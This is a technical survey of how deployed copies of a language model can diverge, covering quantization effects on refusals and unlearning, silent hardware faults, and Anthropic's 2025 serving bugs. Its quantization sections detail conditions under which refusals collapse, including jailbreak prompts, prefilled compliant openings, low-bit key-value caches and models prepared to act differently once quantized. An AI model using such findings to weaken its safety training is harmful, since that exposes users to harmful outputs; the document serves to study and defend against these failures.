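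*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that four quantization methods all made harmful answers more common in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Three of these methods also train the model on extra text. When that text was harmless, the share of harmful answers from Llama rose from 0.3% to between 17% and 42% at INT4. The increase was almost as large at INT8, to between 15% and 42%, even though the rounding steps are about 18 times finer, so the extra training probably caused most of it.

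The fourth method, AWQ, involves no such training. Chen and colleagues tested it under six sampling settings chosen to weaken refusals. The share of harmful answers rose from 18–30% to 30–42% for Llama and from 9–10% to 15–18% for Gemma. The increase was nearly as large at INT8, which is hard to reconcile with other studies that find almost no change at 8 bits.

Quantizing only the key-value cache can also weaken refusals. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded the cached keys and values of eleven models but left the weights unchanged. At 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 90% of the requests it had refused at 16 bits, and Mistral-7B complied with 15%. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 kept nearly all their refusals at 3 bits, but at 2 bits Llama-3.1 lost 58% of them and Gemma-2 lost 92%.

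Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen in vLLM with an FP8 cache, a standard setting. With the E5M2 format, the model complied with 30% of the requests it had previously refused, compared with 7% for E4M3. In a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit steps, it complied with 0.2%. Two replicas with 8-bit caches can therefore differ a lot in how often they refuse.

### Copies that refuse as often, or more

Other studies find little or no loss of safety. For *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five linguists label the answers that Llama-3.1-8B and lower-precision copies of it gave to 1,067 questions. The linguists rated 90.6% of the original's answers safe, compared with 90.8% for a 4-bit copy made with QUIK, a method that leaves the most sensitive weights unrounded. Unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 7.8%. But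 a 2-bit copy made with another method gave 13.5% unsafe answers and more gibberish.

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested five quantization methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of the 15 combinations produced only unusable answers. In the other 14, the rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful English prompts, never rose by more than 2.7 percentage points, and it fell in five. Models quantized with two 8-bit methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), stayed closest to the originals overall.

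The 4-bit format Q4_K_M also did well in two studies. In Kadadekar's tests, it changed the judged refusal rate by at most 2.7 points in each of six models, although one copy failed wider safety checks. Kaya tried it on two models and found no significant shift in either. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies shifted significantly after correction for the number of tests.

Quantization can also increase refusals. Kaya gave Llama-3.2-3B 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get around safety training. The 16-bit original complied with 45% of them and the 4-bit copy with 35%. The copy also refused more harmless requests when they were written in the style of a jailbreak, by 5.7 percentage points, but no more when they were plainly worded. Its lower compliance therefore doesn't mean it was better at recognizing harm.

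### Rounding errors compared with random errors

Any equally large change to the weights might have had these effects. Refusal training in some models might be so fragile that even random changes would weaken it. Kaya tested this in a pre-registered study of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

In one of Kaya's two tests, the software supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request, and the model continued from there. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. Based on Kaya's own labels of a subset of the answers, the increase was 19 points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33). In the other test, which used the jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied less often at 4 bits. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

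For the two models that had shifted, Kaya computed each weight's rounding error, the rounded value minus the original. Kaya then built copies with a different error of the same size. Kaya reversed the sign of every error in some copies, shuffled the errors within groups of weights in others, and replaced the errors with random noise in the rest.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, compliant opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
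|---|---|---|
| The real rounding error | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| The same error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Random errors raised harmful compliance in some copies and lowered it in others, with an average change close to zero. Reversing the real rounding error reversed the estimated shift, and copies with half or twice the real error lay close to a straight line through these results. The direction of the shift therefore seems to depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors.

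The evidence is weaker for Llama. Its three shuffled copies averaged −4.8 points, about half the real shift, so part of the effect may not depend on the exact pattern. Neither of the reversed copies differed significantly from its original. Six random draws also give only a rough estimate of how much such effects vary.

AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B, although both methods used the same number of bits. If this result holds more widely, testing one 4-bit copy is weak evidence of how another behaves, even when both come from the same model.

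### Why average scores miss the change

Operators often check a quantized copy by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each correct token)

Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens of its answer, and also on a small part of its internal activity. Both can change while perplexity, which averages prediction error over thousands of ordinary tokens, barely moves. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, yet the model complied with 15% of the requests it had refused. The Llama-3.2-3B copy with half the real rounding error had a perplexity only about 0.5% higher on harmless answers, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts was already 5.8 percentage points lower.

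Perplexity can also raise a false alarm. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1's perplexity rose to 31, but the model kept over 98% of its refusals. An ordinary check would have caught some of the worst cases, such as Qwen-2.5-7B with a 6-bit cache, whose perplexity rose about 1,800-fold.

General quality scores are no more reliable as a guide to safety. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair the two measures rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

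A multiple-choice safety benchmark can fail to detect that a model no longer refuses harmful requests. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose ability to refuse had been deliberately removed. It scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, the same as the original. But the linguists rated 59% of its written answers safe, compared with 91% for the original.

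A screen that takes fewer resources than a full safety test might help decide which copies need one. Kadadekar's screen measures changes in the wording of refusals, such as less use of the standard opening phrases. It flagged all ten copies that refused less often but kept all or nearly all of their quality, and it rated 23 of the 45 quantized copies low-risk. Kadadekar tuned it on the same 45 copies, so it may do worse on others. *Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes comparing, across precisions, internal signs that a model detects danger, and these measurements might also serve as a screen.

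None of these checks can replace tests on the copy that will run, especially since someone can prepare a model to behave differently once quantized.

### Why the studies disagree

Model size probably explains part of the disagreement. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models, and models trained on less text, lose less general performance at low precision. Refusals partly fit this pattern. In Kadadekar's tests, AWQ and GPTQ reduced refusals by over 60 points in Llama-3.2-1B but by only 21 to 23 in the 3B version. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-Small-24B kept more of its refusals than Mistral-7B did. But even a large model can lose nearly all its refusals at very low precision, as Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98% of them with a 2-bit cache. There is little direct evidence about the much larger models behind commercial services.

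The quantization method that best preserves one model's safety may be the worst for another. On the same questions, this time scored by a judge model, QUIK left Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe answers unchanged but lowered Mistral-7B's by 8.4 points. AWQ lowered Llama's share by 3.6 points and Mistral's by 1.7.

The measured change also depends on the prompts. Qwen2.5-3B complied more often only when its answer began with a compliant opening, while Llama-3.2-3B complied less often only when it began the answer itself. Language can also have a large effect. Al Hakim and colleagues found that with GPTQ, Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe answers to one set of harmful requests fell by 4.6 points in English, 8.4 in Korean and 16.5 in Arabic, so an English-only test would have missed most of the decline.

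These differences can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model and method. Kadadekar found that AWQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by 23 points, while Kaya found no significant change. Kadadekar used direct harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreak prompts, and they may also have made their copies with different software.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. Kaya's 8-bit copies got a different label from the original on 3 to 10% of prompts, although the overall rates barely changed. In a small study, these label changes could look like a real shift.

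### Text that a model was trained to forget

Developers can train a finished model to forget material such as copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning. Quantizing the model afterward sometimes brings the material back. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that this happened at 4 bits but not at 8.

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attributes the recovery to the size of the rounding steps. Unlearning changes each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging other abilities. Suppose it moves the weight in the earlier example from 0.120 to 0.117. INT8 stores 44 before the change and 42 after, but INT4 stores 2 both times. If most weights keep the same INT4 value, the quantized model is almost identical to a quantized copy of the model before unlearning.

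But small changes should survive rounding on average when there are enough of them, as Yuan and Yuan (2026) point out in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*. If many weights each move by 0.003 and the steps are 0.05 apart, about 6% of the weights cross a rounding boundary. Each of these weights moves by a full 0.05, so the average change across all of them, including those that did not move, is still 0.003.

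Yuan and Yuan trace much of the problem to an earlier rounding error, in the unlearning software itself:

1. The software keeps the weights in BF16 and rounds them after every training step.
2. Near 0.12, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart, while a typical training step changes a weight by about 0.00001. The weight rounds back to its old value every time.
3. BF16 numbers are much closer together near zero, so only very small weights can change. In two widely used unlearning programs, 83 to 95% of the weights ended up exactly where they started.
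4. The forgetting therefore depends on weights close to zero. Some 4-bit formats have such coarse steps there that they erase most of the changes.

To test this explanation, Yuan and Yuan switched the training software to stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small changes add up correctly on average. They trained Llama-2-7B to forget a set of news articles, then quantized it to a 4-bit floating-point format. After quantization, the model's score for reproducing the articles word for word was 30.2 with ordinary rounding and 0.09 with stochastic rounding.

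By then, the second model had forgotten too aggressively, which makes the comparison look better than it should. When Yuan and Yuan stopped training earlier, quantization raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 with stochastic rounding. The difference is still strong evidence for their explanation, although the stochastic version also changed the weights by larger amounts, which contributed to the improvement. Quantization mainly restored exact wording, and the model's score on questions about the articles hardly changed.

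The result also depends on the 4-bit format. GPTQ restored little of the text when groups of 64 to 256 weights shared a scale, but it raised the score by 10 points when all the weights in a channel shared one.

Unlearning that is thorough at full precision may not last at lower precision. Of the seven unlearning methods in *DurableUn*, the most effective at full precision was also the one that INT4 reversed most, while accuracy on other material stayed about the same. Some newer methods are more resistant. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of forgotten material at 8 or 4 bits with its own method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports partial recovery, with one score for remembered news content rising by 9.4 points to 28.8 at 4 bits, compared with 35.4 for a model retrained without the articles.

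*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) presents a more general method. It looks for weights that can all shift slightly without undoing the forgetting, which is then likely to survive rounding.

### Quantizing with safety in the objective

Standard methods try to keep a quantized model's outputs close to the original's on average, with no special weight on refusals. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add safety to this goal. They use two reference models, the aligned model that they want to quantize and its predecessor from before safety training. Before rounding, they rescale and rotate the weights so as to minimize

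loss = D(aligned, quantized) − α × D(unaligned, quantized)

D measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ, and α sets the strength of the safety term. The first D covers only the aligned model's most likely tokens, and the second covers the 500 tokens on which the two reference models differ most. The loss is low when the quantized copy stays close to the aligned model and far from the unaligned one.

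With 4-bit weights and activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1 on SafetyBench using this method, compared with 57.5 using the best standard method and 62.6 for the original model. On Qwen2-7B, the gain over the best standard method was only 0.3 points. SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, did not detect the loss of refusals in Kharinaev's altered Llama, so these scores are weak evidence about refusals. However, Wee and colleagues also report better resistance to harmful requests on Qwen2-7B.

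Chen and colleagues repair a quantized model by collecting answers to the same prompts from it and the original, then training it to prefer the original's answers. They change only the weights that matter most for safety. In one test on a 4-bit Llama-2-7B, changing up to 60% of the weights cut the share of harmful answers from 42% to 1.8% in 1.2 hours of GPU time. When only 20% could change, the share was 14%. *Q-realign* (2026) instead uses the quantization step to restore safety that earlier fine-tuning had weakened, which takes within 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card.

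The right repair for a cache depends on where the model stores the information behind its refusals. Keys and values are lists of numbers, and each position in the list is called a channel. If all channels share one scale, the channel with the widest range determines the step size for all of them. If that channel's values span 150, a 4-bit format divides the range into 15 steps of 10, so a channel whose values span only 5 loses almost all its detail.

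Xu and colleagues restore refusals that depend on such narrow channels, as in Gemma-2, by giving each group of 64 channels its own scale. In models where refusals depend on the wide channels or on many layers, the team keeps the most important layers at 16 bits. Choosing the repair for a model takes about 35 minutes of GPU time, and the procedure recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals.

Al Hakim and colleagues keep safety-critical weights at 16 bits and round the rest to 4. In their main tests they protected 60% of the weights, which averages about 11 bits per weight and gives up most of the memory saving. The original Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 15% of harmful requests in Korean, compared with 10% after ordinary AWQ and 66% with the protected weights. The protected copy was safer than the original on this test, but it also differed from the original far more than the unprotected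 copy did.

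## Faulty chips that compute wrong results without an error message

Like quantization, a defective chip can make one replica differ from the others for months, but the operator does not know about the defect. In this kind of failure, called silent data corruption, the chip keeps running but occasionally returns a wrong number, which no error check reports and the software accepts as correct.

### Types of fault

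A transient fault happens once on healthy hardware, for example when a cosmic ray flips a bit, so repeating the calculation gives the right answer. A permanent fault is a physical defect that stays in the chip. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces permanent faults to manufacturing defects that escape testing, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. An intermittent fault also comes from a permanent defect but gives wrong results only some of the time, often because a circuit has become slightly too slow to finish its work in time at certain voltages or clock speeds.

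A transient fault in a calculation usually damages one answer at most. A transient fault that flips a bit in a stored weight can affect answers until the server reloads the model. A permanent or intermittent fault can repeatedly damage answers from the same replica.

Data-centre memory has error correction, which stores extra check bits with the data. The usual scheme corrects one flipped bit and detects two. But the check bits only show whether data changed while in storage. If an arithmetic unit multiplies 3 by 4 and returns 13, the memory stores 13 with check bits that match 13, and every later check passes. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that errors on unprotected links between components can also escape detection, as can three or more flips in the same piece of data.

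### What one flipped bit does

A BF16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If the exponent bits hold the whole number E and the fraction bits hold F, the value is normally

± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

For 0.5, E is 126 and F is 0. The table shows what happens when one bit flips.

| Flipped bit | Sign, exponent, fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
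| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | 1.7 × 10^38 |

The first error is about the size of an ordinary rounding error, while the last can overwhelm every other number in a sum. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. If the exponent bits are numbered from 0 at the low end, changing bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and changing it from 1 to 0 divides by the same amount, as long as the result stays in range. For the highest exponent bit, the factor is 2^128. That bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, so flipping it makes small numbers enormous. In the number 4 the bit is 1, so flipping it leaves about 10^−38, which is practically zero.

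### How common faulty chips are

Operators' figures are hard to compare because some operators count defective devices, some count wrong results, and some count incidents in training.

The early figures, which Meta and Google published before 2025, come from training runs. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs to silent data corruption. Google estimated that such an event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

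Meta (2025) estimated about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips that operators worried about earlier. Meta gave no time period, so the figure doesn't show how often a working chip goes wrong.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking on AI chips already known to be defective. That is about one error every 45 days of continuous checking, so such a chip is hard to catch with a short test.

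The most useful recent count comes from ByteDance's training clusters, where Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*) found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a training loss that was no longer a number. At the average rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a fleet of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, and a single replica on eight GPUs about every 28 years.

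The fault rate may be different in serving than in training, and the average doesn't show how unevenly faults are spread across devices. Every incident recurred on the same device, so a few replicas could have many errors while most had none. The count also depends on screening. All the GPUs had passed stress tests before training began, and as the team removed faulty GPUs, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second.

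Chips that pass their first tests can fail later. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a second ByteDance team, examines 23 defective GPUs from production. A quarter of the faults appeared during testing before deployment, another quarter within two months, and 40% after about a year. When the team reran the workload that had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Temperature, clock speed and memory-error counts looked normal, so the only way to find the faults was to check the results.

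### Deliberate faults in running models

Real faults are too rare to study efficiently, so researchers inject artificial ones by flipping bits while a model runs. Three 2026 studies did this during inference, when a trained model answers requests.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits inside individual GPU instructions while running six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They classified a fault as masked if the output stayed the same, detected if the program crashed, and silent if at least one token changed without warning.

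On average, a single fault was masked 78% of the time. With eight faults in the same run, only 14% of runs were unharmed, as expected if each fault independently had a 22% chance of doing damage (0.78^8 is about 0.14).

Single faults mostly did damage by crashing the program, which an operator would notice. Flips in the lower bits of a 32-bit number crashed the program about 17% of the time and silently changed the output less than 1% of the time. But flips in the highest exponent bit silently changed the output in up to 24% of runs. In one case, such a flip turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37, and the error spread.

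Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured the accuracy of three FP16 models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 tests. In each trial they flipped one bit, either in an intermediate number or in a stored weight. The table gives the three models' average accuracy on yes/no questions (BoolQ) and a programming test (HumanEval).

| When the fault occurred | Yes/no, intermediate number | Yes/no, weight | Programming, intermediate number | Programming, weight |
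|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83.7% | 83.7% | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| While reading the prompt | 82.8% | 82.1% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| At the first token | 79.5% | 83.1% | 38.5% | 37.4% |
| At a later token | 83.7% | 83.7% | 42.0% | 41.9% |

The model was most sensitive to faults in intermediate numbers while generating the first token. In the yes/no test, the first token is the whole answer, so later faults can't matter. In the programming test, later faults had little effect partly because some of them fell after a short program had already ended. Most faults injected at chosen points in one mathematics answer had almost no effect, but faults at two points cut accuracy by up to 10%. These may be places where the model writes a number that the rest of the calculation uses.

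Flipping the highest exponent bit again did the most damage, cutting one model's accuracy on the yes/no questions from 84% to 63%. Integer formats recovered best from flips, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. Half the bits in a BF16 number are exponent bits, compared with a quarter in FP32, so a random flip is more likely to hit an exponent bit in BF16.

The studies' results differ on which layers are most fragile. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when they injected faults into the last three or four layers, where little computation remains to dampen an error. The most sensitive step in those layers was one that turns a long list of numbers into a shorter one. Chai and colleagues also found that the final step, which produces the logits, was the most sensitive component, but in their largest Llama model, the first layer was by far the most fragile. The two teams used different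 models and injected faults at different levels of the software, so an operator can't assume that protecting the last layers is enough.

A mixture-of-experts model was less affected by bit flips in its weights than an ordinary model, because most of its experts were idle at any moment. Its router was highly sensitive to errors but held under 0.1% of the weights.

### Fluent but wrong answers

*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined the wrong answers that models gave to competition mathematics and programming problems when random bits in their weights were flipped. At low error rates, most wrong answers were grammatical text with faulty logic, which is harder to spot than gibberish. As the rate rose, mathematics answers began to switch language or stop early, and eventually became strings of meaningless tokens. Programming answers collapsed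 more suddenly, once more than about one bit in a billion was wrong. In a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, that is about 110 flipped bits.

These results don't show how often a fault produces a fluent wrong answer, because the percentages cover only wrong answers. At the study's lowest error rate, one bit in a trillion, about nine in ten runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model would contain no flipped bit, so many of the fluent mistakes may be errors the model would have made anyway.

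### How real faults differ from injected ones

Injection studies measure what happens once a fault has occurred, so the 22% figure from Chai and colleagues does not show how often users receive a damaged answer. The injected faults also look different from those in data centres.

Fault-injection experiments typically flip one random bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes defects simulated in the circuits of a production GPU, using over three million hours of simulator time. When these defects flipped bits, they usually flipped more than one. Some errors instead replaced the number with zero or infinity.

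Real errors can also follow a pattern. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a single unit of a GPU. It produced wrong numbers at regular intervals across a large table of results, mostly four in a row. In another GPU, a memory fault flipped one bit of a stored number without triggering error correction, which should catch single-bit flips.

One GPU that Zheng and colleagues tested made errors only when the numbers it multiplied fell within certain ranges. A replica with such a chip might answer most prompts correctly and fail repeatedly on a few. This GPU's errors were also tiny, below 0.001, while other GPUs returned values that were far from correct.

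A defect can cause errors in some number formats but not in others. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results in BF16 and FP16, the formats that most served models use, but made errors in other formats, including FP32. However, the faulty unit that Lei and colleagues found did make errors in BF16.

The closest evidence on serving comes from machines that a cloud platform had removed from use. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 of them with healthy machines given identical inputs. Nine produced wrong numbers during the forward pass, which a serving replica also runs. The share of wrong numbers in the attention step's output ranged from under one in 10 billion on the mildest of the nine to about 3% on the worst. On some machines, the errors came in bursts separated by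 long stretches of correct results.

### Refusals under hardware faults

Neither the three inference studies nor the studies of real faulty GPUs measured whether a model still refused harmful requests. The closest result comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that a flipped bit at the first token lowered average accuracy from 62.8% to 60.4% on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. This is weak evidence about refusals, because a model can lose its ability to refuse while its multiple-choice safety scores stay the same.

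Faulty chips could plausibly make one replica more cautious and another less so. Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, and models are most sensitive to faults in intermediate numbers at the first token. Random errors in the weights also shifted refusals in both directions in Kaya's tests. However, a faulty chip's errors may be too rare or too small to matter.

### Faults during training

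A fault in a serving chip affects only the answers from its own replica, so it can be found by comparing that replica with healthy ones. A fault during training can alter the weights, and because every copy inherits the change, comparing copies won't reveal it. The damage is often slight. Tyagi and colleagues simulated permanent faults in 7,664 training runs of two small models, and between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with normal perplexity, depending on the number format and model. Most of the others crashed or produced a worse model. Some models with near-normal perplexity still did worse on language tests. Ma and colleagues studied real faulty machines and found that the pre-training loss stayed close to normal while the weights drifted away from those on healthy machines.

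### Screening chips

Operators test chips before putting them into service and again between jobs. The cloud platform in the study by Ma and colleagues ran stress tests and a short training job with known correct results, and repeated its tests whenever a customer returned a machine. Some of the faulty machines passed these tests at first and failed only after being used for training.

Standard tests miss many bad chips because they don't use the inputs that trigger the fault. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic tests missed over 60% of defective GPUs. In the study by Lei and colleagues, the vendor's diagnostics took hours and caught only two of eight faulty machines, though all eight were unusually hard cases because they had already passed screening. Restarting a chip can also hide a fault. One GPU passed every test after a restart and failed again a month later.

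Replaying the original work on suspect and healthy chips is more reliable, and Zheng and colleagues used it to resolve 40 incidents. Comparing results only where chips exchange data slowed the work by 4.3%, comparing them after every layer by 37%, and after every operation by 684%. Frequent comparisons also made errors rarer on two of the GPUs, probably because they changed the timing.

### Checksums

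A checksum tests a matrix multiplication while the model is running. Suppose the chip multiplies A by B to get C:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of C add up to 41 and 93. The software can get the same totals more cheaply by first adding up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and then multiplying A by that short column:

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If a fault turns the 50 into 58, the second row of C adds up to 101 instead of 93, which reveals the error. For large matrices, the extra arithmetic is small compared with the multiplication itself.

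Rounding makes checksums harder to use, because the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy chip. Lei and colleagues found that errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for BF16 checksums to detect them at a rate similar to that of FP32 checksums. Their system therefore uses the more precise running totals inside the chip. It slowed training by up to 2.6% in tests, and by 0.86% in production, where it checked only a sample of multiplications. But *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) notes that most large multiplications run in vendors' closed software, which operators can't modify to add such checks. Checksums also don't work well for non-linear steps.

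The system caught 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance by comparing the results of calculations that training repeats to save memory. Serving normally has no such repeats, so an operator would have to run extra calculations to make the same check.

For serving, Huang and colleagues propose putting checksums only on the most sensitive multiplications. In their tests, this prevented 80 to 90% of the accuracy loss while covering about 31% of the multiplication work. They estimated the extra computation by counting operations but didn't measure the slowdown.

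### Computing the answer twice

Huang and colleagues also tried generating the first token twice and starting again if the two differed. This caught 82% of the harmful faults they injected while the model read the prompt or chose its first token, and lengthened the wait for that token by 3.4%. The check doesn't cover the rest of the answer. It could also miss a permanent fault if the same chip does both calculations, because the fault could produce the same wrong token both times.

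During training, Xia and colleagues repeat part of the attention step and use checks that need less compute elsewhere, which slows training by 1.7 to 6.8%. Their method also assumes that a fault won't cause the same error twice.

Running every request on two separate replicas avoids that problem but roughly doubles the computation. It also raises false alarms, because batching alone can make healthy replicas disagree. A mismatch is clear evidence of a faulty chip only if both replicas do their arithmetic in the same order and an operator has ruled out software causes such as compiler errors.

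## Serving and compiler errors that affect only some servers

Software faults can make some servers answer differently from others even when every chip works and every copy of the model has the same weights. A router may send requests to the wrong machines, or a compiler may produce a program that picks the wrong tokens. In August and September 2025, three such faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers, and Anthropic took weeks to find them.

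### Three overlapping faults

Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Claude models of different sizes.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Corrected the routing from 4 September |
| Out-of-place tokens appeared in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rolled back the change on 2 September |
| The sampler could drop the likeliest token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

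The routing fault involved a group of servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once. Some short requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. Anthropic doesn't explain why the answers were worse. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to the long-context servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted.

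The fault affected a much larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Even at a steady misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted if each were routed independently. But routing was sticky, meaning that a user's later messages tended to go to the same servers, so some users got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were rarely affected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

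The out-of-place tokens came from a misconfiguration on Anthropic's TPU servers. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

### How the likeliest token disappeared

Claude normally uses top-p sampling, which keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws from those. On TPUs, the probabilities sit on many chips, so the software has to sort them across chips. The fault developed in stages:

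1. The model computes probabilities in BF16, but the part of the TPU that processes them works natively in FP32. To save time, the compiler converts some operations to FP32 by default.
2. Operations that should agree on the highest probability can then disagree. Suppose one of them finds a maximum of 0.4010 in FP32, while another holds the same probability in BF16, where it rounds to 0.4004. If the software keeps only tokens that reach the maximum, the likeliest token fails the test. (These numbers are only an illustration.)
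3. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its sampler occasionally dropped the likeliest token at temperature 0, and added a workaround.
4. In August 2025, engineers traced this behaviour to the mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit operations. They rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.
5. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, a fast routine for finding the likeliest tokens. The routine is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the likeliest token.

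The bug was hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Since the bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, a test that sent prompts one at a time could have missed it.

Anthropic switched to an exact top-k routine, which no longer slowed the servers much, and moved some other operations to FP32. These changes slightly altered which tokens near the top-p threshold can be sampled, so the repaired copies have a slightly different output distribution from the copies before the fault.

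### Why testing missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also test the model by hand, and the company releases the change to a small group first. These checks missed the problems users were reporting. Anthropic says that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token may not spoil the final answer. A fleet-wide average also barely moves when under 1% of requests are affected. A test can't detect misrouted live traffic if its own requests go to the right servers.

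Users noticed problems, but their reports were confusing because the three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers didn't immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

Anthropic announced several changes:

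- It developed evaluations that distinguish a working implementation from a broken one more reliably.
- It will run quality evaluations continuously on the production servers, partly to catch routing errors.
- It will build tools for investigating user reports faster without weakening privacy.
- It added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

Continuous testing in production would probably have the best chance of catching another routing error, but only if enough test requests took the faulty route. Anthropic still asks users to report bad answers.

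### When the product changes and the servers don't

In March and April 2026, Claude Code users again complained of worse answers, but this time the servers were working properly. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company blames three changes to the product software that prepares requests for the model:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April.
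- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software should have done this once per session, but a bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Later tests found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

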